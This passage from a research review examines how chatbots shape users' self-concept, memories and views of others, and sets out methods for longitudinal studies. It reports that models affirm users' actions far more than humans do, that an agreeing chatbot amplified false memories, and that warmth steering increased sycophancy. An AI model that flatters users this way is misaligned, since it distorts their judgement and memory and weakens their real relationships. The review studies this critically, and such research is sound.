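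There is better evidence that reframing can help. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) tested a single session with a chatbot designed to change people's beliefs about a breakup. Among the 173 participants who responded a month later, distress had fallen by 9.8 points in the chatbot group and 7.3 in the control group, a small difference (d = 0.26). The difference had been larger after a week. Both groups then kept improving at rates that did not differ significantly, so the chatbot seems to have given its users an early advantage that they partly kept. The follow-up measured distress, which can fall without any change in what people believe about themselves.

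People's sense that a rewritten story isn't theirs may also wear off. *The AI Memory Gap* (2025) asked 184 adults to recall whether they had produced certain ideas and texts alone or with AI, and found that people misremember. If the same happens with diaries, a sentence that felt foreign at first may seem like the user's own months later. Researchers could test this by asking people to reread old entries and pick out the sentences they wrote themselves.

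### Picking up a chatbot's phrases

In *Co-Constructing Meaning with Large Language Models* (2025), Fan and Liu followed 16 adults in China with mild to moderate emotional distress. Participants talked to Baidu's chatbot Ernie Bot twice a week for four weeks, kept a diary, and gave a final interview two weeks after the last session.

Over the four weeks, the overlap between users' wording and the chatbot's rose from 14.8% to 31.6%. Users referred back to the chatbot's earlier statements an average of 1.2 times in the first week and 3.3 times in the fourth. A quarter of them (four people) wrote that it had given them a new way to see a problem, such as treating a conflict at work as a chance to practise being assertive. Scores on a questionnaire about finding meaning in difficult experiences rose from 23.8 to 28.4.

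These changes are consistent with the chatbot reshaping people's stories, but they could have other causes. Fan and Liu recruited people who were distressed, and many distressed people feel better a month later whatever they do. One participant credited "just typing about my worries", which people can also do in a diary. The overlap in wording could have grown because users kept returning to the same topics, or because there was increasingly more chatbot text for their words to match. A useful check would be to compare each user's words with what the chatbot told somebody else about a similar problem, as Rahman and colleagues did in their study of advice.

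Fan and Liu also report that users who saw the chatbot as more empathic adopted more of its language (a correlation of 0.44, p = 0.04). But with 16 people, a correlation of that size gives a p-value of about 0.09 on the usual two-sided test, and the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.07 to 0.77.

A small study with long interviews can establish that a reaction occurs and describe it in detail. Yang and colleagues found that people variously treated the rewritten text as a mirror, as another self or as advice from an outsider, and researchers could now ask about each of these in a larger study. But small samples give only a rough idea of how common a reaction is. In the same study, 19 of 28 people felt that the text had become less true to them, so the share among similar people could plausibly be anywhere from about half to four-fifths. Small samples can also miss rare harms.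 If one user in 20 reacted badly to a chatbot, a study of 16 people would have a 44% chance of including none of them.

### Conversations with a future self

Future self-continuity is how connected people feel to the person they will become. People who feel more connected tend to save more money and do better academically, so psychologists have long tried to strengthen the feeling, for example by having students write letters to their future selves.

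*Future You* (Pataranutaporn, Winson and colleagues, 2024) used a chatbot instead. Participants aged 18 to 30 answered questions about their lives and hopes and uploaded a photograph, which the system aged. GPT-3.5 used their answers to write a backstory, then played each participant at age 60. The experiment had 344 participants and three control groups, and everyone completed the same scales before and after. The table gives the average changes in points on seven-point scales.

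| Group | Future self-continuity | Anxiety | Self-esteem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about their life, then a chat with their future self | +0.42 | −0.68 | +0.10 |
| Questions about their life only | +0.22 | −0.04 | +0.06 |
| Chat with a general assistant | +0.06 | −0.12 | +0.10 |
| Neither | 0.00 | +0.21 | −0.03 |

People who only answered the questions showed about half of the rise in future self-continuity. The conversation added another 0.20 points, a small but statistically significant amount. It also reduced anxiety compared with the questions alone, though the difference from the general assistant was just short of significance. Neither self-esteem nor self-insight changed reliably. The researchers took all their measurements on the day of the session, so it is unclear whether the benefits lasted. The two groups that answered the life questions were also smaller (73 and 76 people,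 compared with 103 and 92), possibly because more people in them dropped out or failed the checks.

In a later *Future You* study, Albrecht, Yin and colleagues (2025) compared three versions of a simulated future self (a text chat, a voice and a talking avatar) with a neutral chatbot. All three raised future self-continuity, and they did not differ significantly. But the experiment had only 92 people in four groups, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference between the versions.

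Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins*, tested whether talking to a simulated future self could influence real decisions. They recruited 192 people aged 18 to 28 who were torn between two options, such as medical school and law school. Some talked to a version of themselves that had taken one path, some talked to one version for each path, and some talked to those two and a third that had taken a path the system suggested. The control group thought the decision through without AI.

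Hearing from only one side had an uncertain effect. Of the people who met only the self who had chosen their first option, 18.4% (seven people) switched to that option, compared with 8.1% (three people) of the control group. The difference was not significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.068), although the abstract calls the effect of one-sided avatars significant.

The suggested third path had a clearer effect. Eight of the 40 people who met that future self chose that path, while only one of the 37 people in the control group chose an option outside their original two. Poonsiriwong and colleagues see this as AI expanding people's choices, and it could help someone stuck between two poor options. But nobody had suggested a third option to the control group. A fairer comparison would give a control group the same suggestion in a sentence of plain text. A follow-up a year later would show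 whether people had acted on the suggestion and were glad they had.

Future self-continuity rose about as much in the control group (0.36 points) as in the groups that met an avatar (0.32 to 0.51 points). The benefit of a simulated future self therefore looks substantial compared with doing nothing, but much smaller compared with imagining the future unaided for a few minutes.

All these future selves tell encouraging stories. In the first study's example, a user who hopes to teach biology in Boston hears from a future self who has retired from teaching biology and remembers the job fondly. Poonsiriwong and colleagues designed every path to turn out well. A hopeful story may motivate someone who feels stuck, but it isn't evidence that they would enjoy teaching. None of the three experiments tested whether participants became overconfident about the path described to them.

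### Avatars and clones

Research on digital selves began well before chatbots could hold a conversation. In 2007 Nick Yee and Jeremy Bailenson gave people avatars in virtual reality and found that those with attractive avatars stood closer to a stranger and shared more about themselves. People with taller avatars bargained harder. Yee and Bailenson named this the Proteus effect, after the shape-changing Greek god, and explained it with Bem's self-perception theory. In a 2009 experiment they ran with Nicolas Ducheneaut, people who had used taller avatars also bargained harder face to face immediately afterwards.

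Researchers assigned the avatars in these experiments at random, so the avatars caused the differences. But the experiments mainly measured behaviour, and someone can act confidently for ten minutes without starting to think of themselves as confident.

Studies of artificially aged avatars provide more evidence from outside the laboratory. In research that Pataranutaporn and colleagues review, bank customers who saw aged pictures of themselves were 16% more likely to pay into a retirement account. Convicted offenders who talked with an older version of themselves in virtual reality drank and overspent less a week later, although the comparison was with their own earlier behaviour. First-year students who used a phone app were less committed to their goals at first, and three months later showed only signs of greater focus on the future.

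A clone imitates the user as they are now, so it could have a different effect from an idealised future self. *Talking to an AI Mirror* (2025) tested self-clone chatbots for mental health support. Users compared the experience to talking to themselves or keeping a journal, and one said that the chatbot "knew what I needed to hear". In a follow-up after three months, messages were still about 14 words long and conversations had lengthened slightly, from 13.0 turns to 15.4, so the appeal wasn't only novelty, at least for those who took part again. But continued use doesn't show whether the clone changed anyone's self-concept. To test that, researchers could give some people a faithful clone and others one that is slightly more confident than they are, then compare their self-ratings a few weeks later.

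### Changing what people remember

People judge themselves partly by what they remember doing, so a system that alters their memories could change their self-concept without describing them. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested whether a chatbot can implant false memories. They showed 200 people a silent video of an armed robbery. Three of the four groups then answered 25 questions, five of them misleading. One misleading question mentioned the car the robbers had arrived in, although they had come on foot. One group answered in a written survey, one answered a chatbot with a fixed script, and one answered a chatbot instructed to agree with them and elaborate. The table shows the average share of the five false details that people in each group later remembered as true.

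| Group | Same day | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| No misleading questions | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Written survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Chatbot that agreed and elaborated | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The two chatbots asked the same questions, so the gap of nearly ten points between them on the first day comes from the agreement and elaboration. This gap is some of the clearest evidence that affirmation can make a false belief persist. The affirming chatbot's effect lasted a week, although the difference between its group and the group asked no misleading questions shrank from 26 points to 16 as the second group's memories got worse. A user who misremembers an argument and gets a sympathetic, detailed reply from an ordinary assistant is in a similar position, even though ordinary assistants don't question people using planted falsehoods.

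AI-edited pictures can have a similar effect. In *Synthetic Human Memories*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people a set of photographs, and later showed some participants edited versions or AI-generated videos. People who watched videos made from edited photographs reported about twice as many false memories as people who saw the originals again, and were more confident in those memories.

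Both experiments concerned events unrelated to the participants' own lives. Older research suggests that people can also form false memories of their own past. Pataranutaporn and colleagues describe a study in which half of the participants came to remember at least part of an invented childhood event after seeing a doctored photograph and doing imagination exercises over three interviews. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis by Alan Scoboria and others that combined eight such studies, with 423 participants, and found that about 30% formed a false memory. The figure rose to 46% when researchers included personal details in the suggestion, had people imagine the event and showed no photograph. An assistant with memory has personal details about its user and can easily ask them to imagine an event. But it may carry less authority than the researchers, who often claim that a relative has confirmed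 the event.

The same techniques might help people. Pataranutaporn and colleagues suggest that edited images could make traumatic memories less painful, for example by turning a gloomy day into a sunny one, but they did not test whether this reduces distress. Cognitive reframing changes how a person interprets an event without altering the evidence of what happened. A man who decides that losing his job pushed him into better work can still check that interpretation against the facts, but he has lost some of the evidence if his only picture of his last day there is doctored. Trials of such tools should therefore measure distress and ask factual questions about the event, then repeat both some weeks later. A good result would be less distress with no loss of accuracy.

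## Testing whether assistants change how users see other people

Most of the experiments so far asked people about themselves. Two teams, which share two researchers, have tested whether an assistant also changes how people judge a quarrel or feel about their friends and family. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (*Science*, March 2026), Myra Cheng and colleagues studied single conversations about conflicts. Ibrahim and colleagues followed people through three weeks of conversations. Both teams found that affirmation had an effect, but their results seem to conflict on whether it distorts how users see a quarrel.

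### How often assistants take the user's side

Cheng and colleagues first measured how often 11 language models endorse what a user has done. They used 3,027 requests for advice that people had already answered, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as faking a supervisor's signature. All the models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, date from 2025 or earlier.

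On the requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models' rate was about 48 percentage points higher. The models also endorsed the user's action in 51% of the Reddit posts and 47% of the harmful statements. The paper's best-known figure, that AI affirmed users "49% more often than humans", appears to be the average of 48, 51 and 47, although it is worded like a ratio.

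The human baseline in that average is weaker than it appears. Reddit readers endorsed 0% of the actions only because the researchers had picked posts where readers blamed the writer, and the paper gives no human rate for the harmful statements. According to the 2025 preprint, the models had to answer the Reddit posts with only a verdict, so a model that guessed at random would have cleared the writer about half the time. The other two percentages exclude replies that took no clear position, which were the majority. The typical model took a clear position on only 885 of the requests for advice (29%), although other ways of counting gave the same pattern.

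Researchers also debate which people the models should be compared with. In a letter to *Science*, quoted by the blog Simanaitis Says (2026), Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University questioned the use of highly rated online comments and expert answers as the comparison. Cheng and colleagues reply in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* that the findings held when they used judgements from online workers instead. They add that the right comparison depends on the role people expect an assistant to play, and leave open whether people close to the user would give different answers. Someone who asks an assistant about a quarrel might otherwise have asked a friend, who might also have sided with them.

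### Feeling in the right

Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 Americans. (The preprint covered only two, with 1,604 people.) In the first two experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from the Reddit forum. In all four, readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had not. Participants read a reply that either defended or criticised their behaviour, and wrote a message to the other person. They then rated from 1 to 7 how much they thought they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising or changing something about themselves.

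In the third experiment, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight turns. The table shows how much higher or lower participants' ratings were after affirming replies than after critical ones, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.07 (1.75 to 2.39) | −1.34 (−1.65 to −1.03) |
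| Imagined conflict, reply supposedly from an AI or a person | 801 | +1.55 (1.21 to 1.88) | −1.04 (−1.36 to −0.71) |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) |

The effects were smaller when the conflict was real and people could compare the reply with their own memories, rather than knowing only what was on the screen, as they did when they imagined a quarrel. The confidence intervals in the third experiment imply effect sizes (d) of roughly 0.6 for feeling in the right and 0.25 for willingness to repair. The conversation therefore affected how people judged their past behaviour more than what they planned to do next.

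Replies in a warm, friendly style were not significantly more influential. Participants trusted a reply less if they thought an AI had written it, but it influenced their judgement of the conflict about as much. This fits the older finding that people respond to flattery even when they discount the flatterer.

The messages to the other person provide evidence closer to behaviour. In them, 75% of people who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an affirming one. This analysis was exploratory, and apologising to an imaginary person is easier than apologising to a real one.

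The affirming replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may explain part of the effect. According to Stanford University's account of the research (2026), participants found the affirming and critical versions equally objective. The affirming replies rarely told users outright that they were right, and tended to support them in neutral, academic-sounding language.

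### Two assistants that both took a side

The live-chat experiment can't show which assistant changed people's minds. According to the preprint, one version of GPT-4o had instructions to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". On average, people rated how much they were in the right at roughly 5.2 after talking to the first and 4.2 after the second. They gave this rating only after the chat, and the experiment had no comparison group that didn't chat. If they would have averaged 5.2 without chatting, the critical assistant caused the entire difference.

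Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral group, and explain that people often took neutral replies as implicit approval. Conlon and Schwardmann, whose own experiment included a group without a chatbot, object that Cheng and colleagues' comparison can't show how AI advice differs from no advice.

The live-chat experiment also doesn't establish that the people who felt more in the right were mistaken, and some of them probably weren't. Reddit users had judged the imagined conflicts, but nobody heard the other side of the real ones, and the researchers had deliberately asked about ambiguous situations, such as leaving someone out or getting involved in somebody else's business.

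### Support that people expect from friends

Ibrahim and colleagues compared an affirming assistant with a neutral one, which better isolates the effect of affirmation. Both ran on GPT-4o, which tends to affirm users even without instructions to do so, so the researchers added a second step to remove any validating language from the neutral assistant's replies.

In their first study, 228 participants described a situation they needed advice on, then rated how important several kinds of support would be, either from someone close to them or from an AI. They wanted more understanding and care (d = 0.77) and more recognition of their strengths (d = 0.64) from a person than from an AI, but there was no significant difference for practical advice.

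In the second study, 391 people discussed such a situation with one of the two assistants. The affirming assistant scored higher for understanding and care (d = 0.54) and for recognising people's strengths (d = 0.73), which are what people mainly look for in friends and family. It did not score higher for practical advice.

The third study tested whether talking to an affirming assistant affects how people approach those close to them. Each of the 592 participants named a friend, partner or relative they would normally turn to, talked to an assistant, and then imagined discussing the same situation with that person. After talking to the affirming assistant, participants expected to need more effort to make the person understand (d = 0.18, p = 0.03). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about the situation enough (d = 0.26). Both effects were somewhat larger for friends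 and relatives than for romantic partners.

These differences in expectation are small, and participants did not go on to have the conversation. Someone who expects the conversation to be hard work might put off calling a friend who would have understood at once. But feeling that one has talked enough isn't necessarily bad, since someone who has calmed down may not need to discuss the problem again.

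### Three weeks of personal advice

The fourth study comes closest to measuring drift in social beliefs. Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to an affirming, neutral or challenging assistant, or to no assistant. The challenging version questioned people's views and offered counterarguments. People with an assistant had 12 conversations over three weeks, choosing from 16 topics. The researchers designed these topics around questionable decisions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, where uncritical support could do harm.

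The table compares the affirming assistant with the neutral one. A minus sign means that the affirming group scored lower.

| Outcome | Effect size (d) | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with real-life social interactions | −0.20 | Yes |
| Inclination to ask the assistant for advice, relative to friends and family | 0.19 | Yes |
| Feeling understood by other people | −0.08 | No |
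| Time spent with others | −0.03 | No |
| Intellectual humility | 0.01 | No |
| Rating oneself above the average person | 0.06 | No |
| Rating oneself above people one knows | 0.11 | No (p = 0.08) |

Satisfaction with social interactions averaged 5.51 out of 7 in the affirming group and 5.70 in the neutral group. Both groups spent about the same amount of time with others, so the affirming assistant does not seem to have made its users withdraw. They may have found the same company less satisfying, but time spent with others doesn't measure how those interactions went.

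The satisfaction result needs replication because the researchers had planned to record satisfaction only as an exploratory measure, which makes a chance finding more likely. The result remained significant after correction for comparing several groups (p = 0.022), but that correction covers only comparisons within the same set of hypotheses. Before collecting data, the researchers had named four main outcomes: feeling understood by other people, intellectual humility, self-ratings, and the preference for advice from AI or people. Only the preference for advice showed a significant difference, which did not depend noticeably on the strength of people's social networks or their prior trust in AI.

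Self-ratings did not clearly rise, whereas Rathje and colleagues found that people rated themselves more favourably straight after a flattering chat about politics. Such a rise may fade before a later survey, or personal dilemmas may produce a smaller rise than political arguments do.

### What the group without AI can show

Comparing affirming and neutral assistants doesn't show how using an assistant affects people overall. If people who used no AI would have averaged 5.70 for satisfaction, the same as the neutral group, then the affirming assistant lowered satisfaction and the neutral one had no effect. If they would have averaged 5.51, the same as the affirming group, then the affirming assistant had no effect and the neutral one improved people's social lives, perhaps by helping them see other points of view. If they would have averaged 5.90, both assistants lowered satisfaction.

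Data from the group without AI can't answer this, because its members completed only the first and last surveys, and the researchers tracked satisfaction in the weeks between them. The main paper reports no comparison with this group for any outcome. A comparison of final scores couldn't have separated the assistant's effect from that of everything else the other groups did, including thinking about a personal problem 12 times and filling in a survey after each conversation. A better control group would write about the same topics and complete the same surveys.

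It is also unclear which version an ordinary assistant resembles. GPT-4o's unedited replies fall somewhere between the two, and newer models have replaced it. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models and found no trend towards more sycophancy over time. But those messages were about choices such as investments and donations, so the trend could differ for advice about friends.

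The assistants in the three-week study had no memory of earlier conversations, but people still felt slightly more understood by the affirming and neutral ones as the weeks went on. Memory might strengthen that feeling, since users wouldn't have to explain their circumstances again.

### Why satisfaction might fall

Ibrahim and colleagues favour the explanation that people compare their assistant with their friends, who may seem less special if the assistant is almost as understanding. People in the neutral group felt more understood by other people than by their assistant, by 0.56 points on average. In the affirming group, this gap was only 0.13 points.

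To test this idea, the researchers used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable. The affirming assistant narrowed the gap by 0.43 points. Among people with the same assistant, those whose gap was one point narrower were roughly 0.18 points less satisfied with their social interactions. Multiplying the two figures gives about 0.08 points, or 41% of the total difference in satisfaction.

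Only the first of those two numbers comes from random assignment. The second is a correlation, which could arise even if people never compared the assistant with other people. The gap is the difference between how understood people feel by others and how understood they feel by the assistant. Someone whose friends let them down that month would have a narrow gap and low satisfaction, whatever they thought of the assistant. But the affirming assistant mainly changed how understood people felt by the AI. The calculation would then attribute part of the drop in satisfaction to the gap even if feeling understood by an AI had no effect on satisfaction.

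One of the study's results fits this objection. How well people felt the AI understood them did not by itself explain the drop in satisfaction. Ibrahim and colleagues think this suggests that the comparison matters more than the AI's performance alone, but the same result would be expected if satisfaction depended only on how people's friends had treated them.

The percentages from such analyses are also easy to overinterpret. The researchers estimate that feeling understood accounts for 59% of the increase in people's inclination to ask the assistant for advice, the helpfulness of the conversations for 48% and good mood for 34%. These add up to 141% because the three factors overlap, so they can't be shares of separate causes.

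A stronger test would randomly vary how well the assistant seems to understand users while holding constant how much it agrees with them. One version could summarise the user's position accurately without endorsing it, and another could give equally neutral advice without the summary. If satisfaction fell among users of the first version, removing sycophancy alone would not prevent the problem.

### Whether users blame the other person more

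In an additional preregistered study of 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether the affirming assistant gave people a worse opinion of whoever they had discussed, which would be a simpler explanation for the drop in satisfaction. After a single conversation about a conflict, people who had talked to the affirming assistant blamed the other person no more than those who had talked to the neutral one, and were no less inclined to consider the other person's perspective.

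This looks inconsistent with Cheng and colleagues' results, where the affirming assistant made a large difference after similar conversations. A small sample is unlikely to be the reason, because if the 1,099 people were split evenly between two groups, the study had a better than 90% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2.

The comparison groups probably explain much of the disagreement. Cheng and colleagues' critical assistant told people that they had behaved badly, which could by itself make them doubt themselves and want to apologise. Ibrahim and colleagues' neutral assistant did not tell people this. If people read neutral replies as mild approval, as Cheng and colleagues observed, both the neutral and affirming groups received some approval, and any difference between them should be much smaller.

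The two teams also measured different beliefs. Cheng and colleagues asked about the user's own behaviour, while Ibrahim and colleagues asked about the other person's. A woman who cancelled dinner with a friend at the last minute might come to think she had good reason to, without thinking the friend was wrong to be hurt. Cheng and colleagues' results therefore show a change in how people judge themselves within a relationship, but not necessarily in their social beliefs.

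The kinds of conflict the two teams studied may have added to this difference. Every real conflict in Cheng and colleagues' experiment resembled one of four situations in which the participant's own conduct was open to question. The researchers turned away 881 of 1,713 recruits, mostly or entirely because they recalled nothing similar. Such conflicts give people a lot of room to revise their opinion of themselves. Someone whose flatmate stole from them has less to reconsider about their own behaviour, and an affirming assistant might instead confirm their low opinion of the flatmate.

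Users' own accounts of everyday use are mixed. Young American adults in *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?* (2026) noticed that a chatbot is told only one side of a conflict, and one worried that it can have "bias in your favor". In *From Content to Strategy* (2026), an interview study of people who use AI to help them communicate, about half of the participants saw little or no effect on their relationships. Others said it had helped, in some cases by showing them how the other person might see things. People are poor judges of how a conversation has influenced them, but these accounts suggest that the effect depends on both what the assistant brings up and whether it agrees with the user.

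One experiment could resolve most of the disagreement. It would assign people with a recent conflict to an affirming, neutral or critical assistant, or to writing about the conflict without a reply, and ask both teams' questions before and after. About 700 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting an effect size of 0.15. If both parties to some of the conflicts took part, researchers could also check whether their beliefs about each other became more accurate. A single conversation would not show what happens after twelve, so longer studies should also include the blame questions.

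### Which assistant people choose

In Ibrahim and colleagues' fifth study, 500 people tried all three assistants, unlabelled and in random order. 54.6% chose to continue with the affirming one, compared with the 33% expected by chance. People who chose it were more likely than those who chose either alternative to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. Those who preferred the challenging assistant more often praised its objectivity.

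Conlon and Schwardmann found a limit to this preference. Their participants rated an extra-sycophantic chatbot as less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, and were slightly less willing to use it again (p < 0.10). This is compatible with the earlier result because the ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, and people may like some affirmation without wanting more and more. The topic could also matter, since people may want flattery after a quarrel but have little use for it when estimating a tax bill.

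## Running a study over weeks and months

A study of a single conversation can show that an assistant shifts a belief for a few minutes, but drift outlasts a conversation or builds up over many, so testing for it takes at least weeks. Most of the longer trials so far have measured loneliness, well-being or attachment to the chatbot, and only a few have measured what people believed about themselves or others.

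### Choosing a comparison group

To find out whether an assistant's replies affect people, researchers need a comparison group that does the same thinking without replies. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) describes a ten-day trial by Soh and colleagues with such a group. Some participants reflected on their careers in conversation with GPT-4o, while others did the same activities in an online journal. Those who talked to GPT-4o ended up less committed to their career plans. Reflection alone can't explain this result, because the journal group reflected too. The trial is also one of the few long ones that measured self-concept directly. The change may not have been bad, since people are sometimes right to doubt a career plan.

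To measure how a product affects someone's life overall, a study should have the comparison group spend the time on something else. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. The groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or how they thought the activity had affected their relationships. One of the 18 questions about social health asked how people felt about their understanding of themselves, but the paper gives only the combined score. Guingrich and Graziano also measured self-esteem four times but did not report how the groups compared.

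Replika users who saw the chatbot as more humanlike also said it had affected their relationships more (a correlation of 0.52). In the word-game group, people who attributed more of a mind to the games also reported larger effects from them (0.33). The Replika correlation could mean that seeing a chatbot as a person increases its influence, but the word-game result suggests that part of the correlation may arise because some people give stronger answers to every question.

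A third option is to compare with a different kind of conversation. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 2,302 people in the UK. Of those who discussed their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, 75% later said they had followed its advice. According to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*, the researchers asked about this two weeks later, and the figure was still 60% for severe problems and high-stakes recommendations. Yet the trial found no long-term benefit to well-being compared with casual conversation. Following advice could lead to a change of belief, though it isn't one itself. For example, a man who confronts his brother because an assistant suggested it may start to think of himself as assertive.

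### What to vary

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic, which made nine groups. Voice users ended up slightly less lonely than text users, by 0.03 to 0.04 points on a four-point scale, or about a twentieth of a standard deviation. People assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose freely, by 0.03 points. The study did not measure self-concept.

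Those comparisons also adjust for how long people used the chatbot, which weakens them. People used the neutral voice for 5.6 minutes a day and the expressive voice for 6.2, against 4.4 for text, so the type of chatbot affected the amount of use. Someone who spends ten minutes a day typing to a chatbot is probably keener on it than someone who spends ten minutes talking to an expressive voice. Comparing people with equal use therefore undoes some of the benefit of random assignment.

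Fang and colleagues also found that people who used ChatGPT more were lonelier and socialised less by the end of the study, after accounting for how lonely and social they were at the start. But participants chose how far to exceed the minimum, and their daily averages ranged from 1 minute to nearly 28. Someone whose friends moved away that month might have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more as a result. To measure the effect of heavier use, researchers would have to assign it, for example by asking one group to use ChatGPT for five minutes a day and another for thirty.

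In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had about 2,000 UK adults talk to the open model Llama-3.1-70B for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of five levels of model warmth, to emotional or political topics, and to a version with or without memory. Because the three assignments were independent, everyone contributed to all three comparisons, including one between 999 people whose version had memory and 997 whose version did not.

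Kirk and colleagues controlled warmth with a steering vector, a set of numbers added to the model's internal activity to push its replies in a chosen direction. Adding more of the vector made the model more personal and eager to build a relationship, while subtracting it made the model cold and formal. Users can often change an assistant's manner by asking, which would make it harder to compare levels of warmth over four weeks. In simulated tests, strongly steered models barely changed when a user asked for a different style, whereas models given only written instructions moved by about four points on a ten-point scale.

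Steering the model to be warmer also made it more sycophantic. On a standard test, it gave sycophantic answers 37% of the time at the coldest setting and 89% at the warmest (both slightly beyond the range used in the trial). The warm and cold versions in the trial therefore also differed in sycophancy, which may explain part of any difference in their effects.

People also bring habits from other chatbots. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave 110 users of AI companions a new, generic chatbot to talk to once a week. By the third week, their perceptions of it had moved significantly closer to their perceptions of their own companion. The study had no comparison group, so growing familiarity with any chatbot might have had the same effect. Still, researchers should record participants' use of other chatbots before and during the trial, especially now that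 most people who volunteer for such a study already have an assistant.

### How many people to recruit

Power is the chance that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. With two equal groups and the usual 5% threshold for significance, a study needs roughly this many people in each group for 80% power:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% target. Halving the effect size quadruples the number of people.

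| Effect size (d) | People needed per group | Recruits per group if 20% drop out |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 175 | 220 |
| 0.2 | 390 | 490 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 | 1,960 |

Effects were about 0.2 in the three-week trial of affirming and neutral assistants, so 390 people per group is a sensible minimum for a similar study. Asking the same questions before the trial can reduce this number. If scores before and after correlate at 0.7, adjusting for the first score cuts it by about half, to 200 per group.

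Some questions need far more people. To test whether memory makes a sycophantic assistant more influential, researchers need four groups (sycophantic or neutral, with or without memory). They have to compare the effect of sycophancy with memory to its effect without memory, and each estimate has its own error. Detecting a gap of 0.2 between the two effects takes about 3,100 people in total, compared with about 780 to detect a difference of 0.2 between two groups.

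A small trial that finds no effect may have missed a real one. Guingrich and Graziano's trial had 155 participants who finished, which gave it an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect was about 0.45 standard deviations or larger. Even if the two groups' averages had been identical, the true effect could plausibly have been as large as 0.3 standard deviations in either direction.

### How long to run the study and when to ask

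Some effects fade with repeated use, and others appear only after it. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people rated the warm versions of the assistant 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale after the first conversation, but only 4 points more after the twentieth. A one-week study would have overestimated how engaging people find a warm assistant over time.

Beliefs about AI changed in the opposite way. After four weeks, users of the warm versions were 4.9 points more inclined to think that AI systems really are conscious. A parallel study of 1,506 people who had a single session found no reliable difference a month later. Kirk and colleagues didn't randomly assign people to the two studies, but they recruited both samples from the same pool.

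Researchers should give every participant the full questionnaire before assigning groups, then repeat it every week or two. They can ask a few questions more often, ideally with some before the day's conversation rather than all after it. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) describes an experiment in which an AI companion relieved loneliness throughout a week of daily use, but the benefit did not accumulate from session to session. Researchers who only questioned people right after each chat could mistake such temporary relief for a lasting change.

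If a study has only one final survey, the last day is a poor time to run it. Kirk and colleagues asked participants every Friday how sad they felt that the week's conversations had ended. Average sadness rose over the month, mainly because of the last week, when participants were about to lose access altogether.

A follow-up some weeks after a trial can show whether a change persists, provided researchers also ask who kept using the assistant. If everyone did, a remaining difference between the groups could come from current use rather than a lasting effect of the trial. Four weeks after Guingrich and Graziano's trial, 14 of the 65 Replika users who replied had continued using it for at least a few days, compared with 40 of 65 word-game players.

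### When people drop out

Dropout can make an assistant appear to change people's beliefs when it doesn't. Suppose a study has two groups of 100 people, and in each group half rate their friendships at 40 and half at 60. One group uses an assistant that changes nobody's mind, but 20 of the less satisfied people in that group get bored and leave. The average among those who remain is 52.5, compared with 50 in the other group. That difference is a quarter of a standard deviation, as large as many of the effects researchers are looking for.

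The best protection is to keep surveying people who stop using the assistant, and to pay them for surveys separately from use. Researchers can then do an intention-to-treat analysis, which compares all participants in their assigned groups, however much they took part. This may understate the assistant's effect on people who actually use it, but it preserves the balance that random assignment created.

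Kirk and colleagues let participants miss one session a week, and 91% of those who started reached the final day, with no sign that dropout differed between groups. Guingrich and Graziano analysed only the 85% who finished. When researchers can't avoid losing people, they should at least report how those who left differed at the start from those who stayed, and calculate how different the missing answers would need to be to overturn the result.

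### Analysing repeated answers

Five weekly answers from one person are not equivalent to answers from five people, because someone who feels lonely one week probably will the next. A mixed-effects model handles this by giving each person their own starting level and their own trend:

score = (average start + personal difference) + (average trend + personal difference + extra trend with the assistant) × weeks

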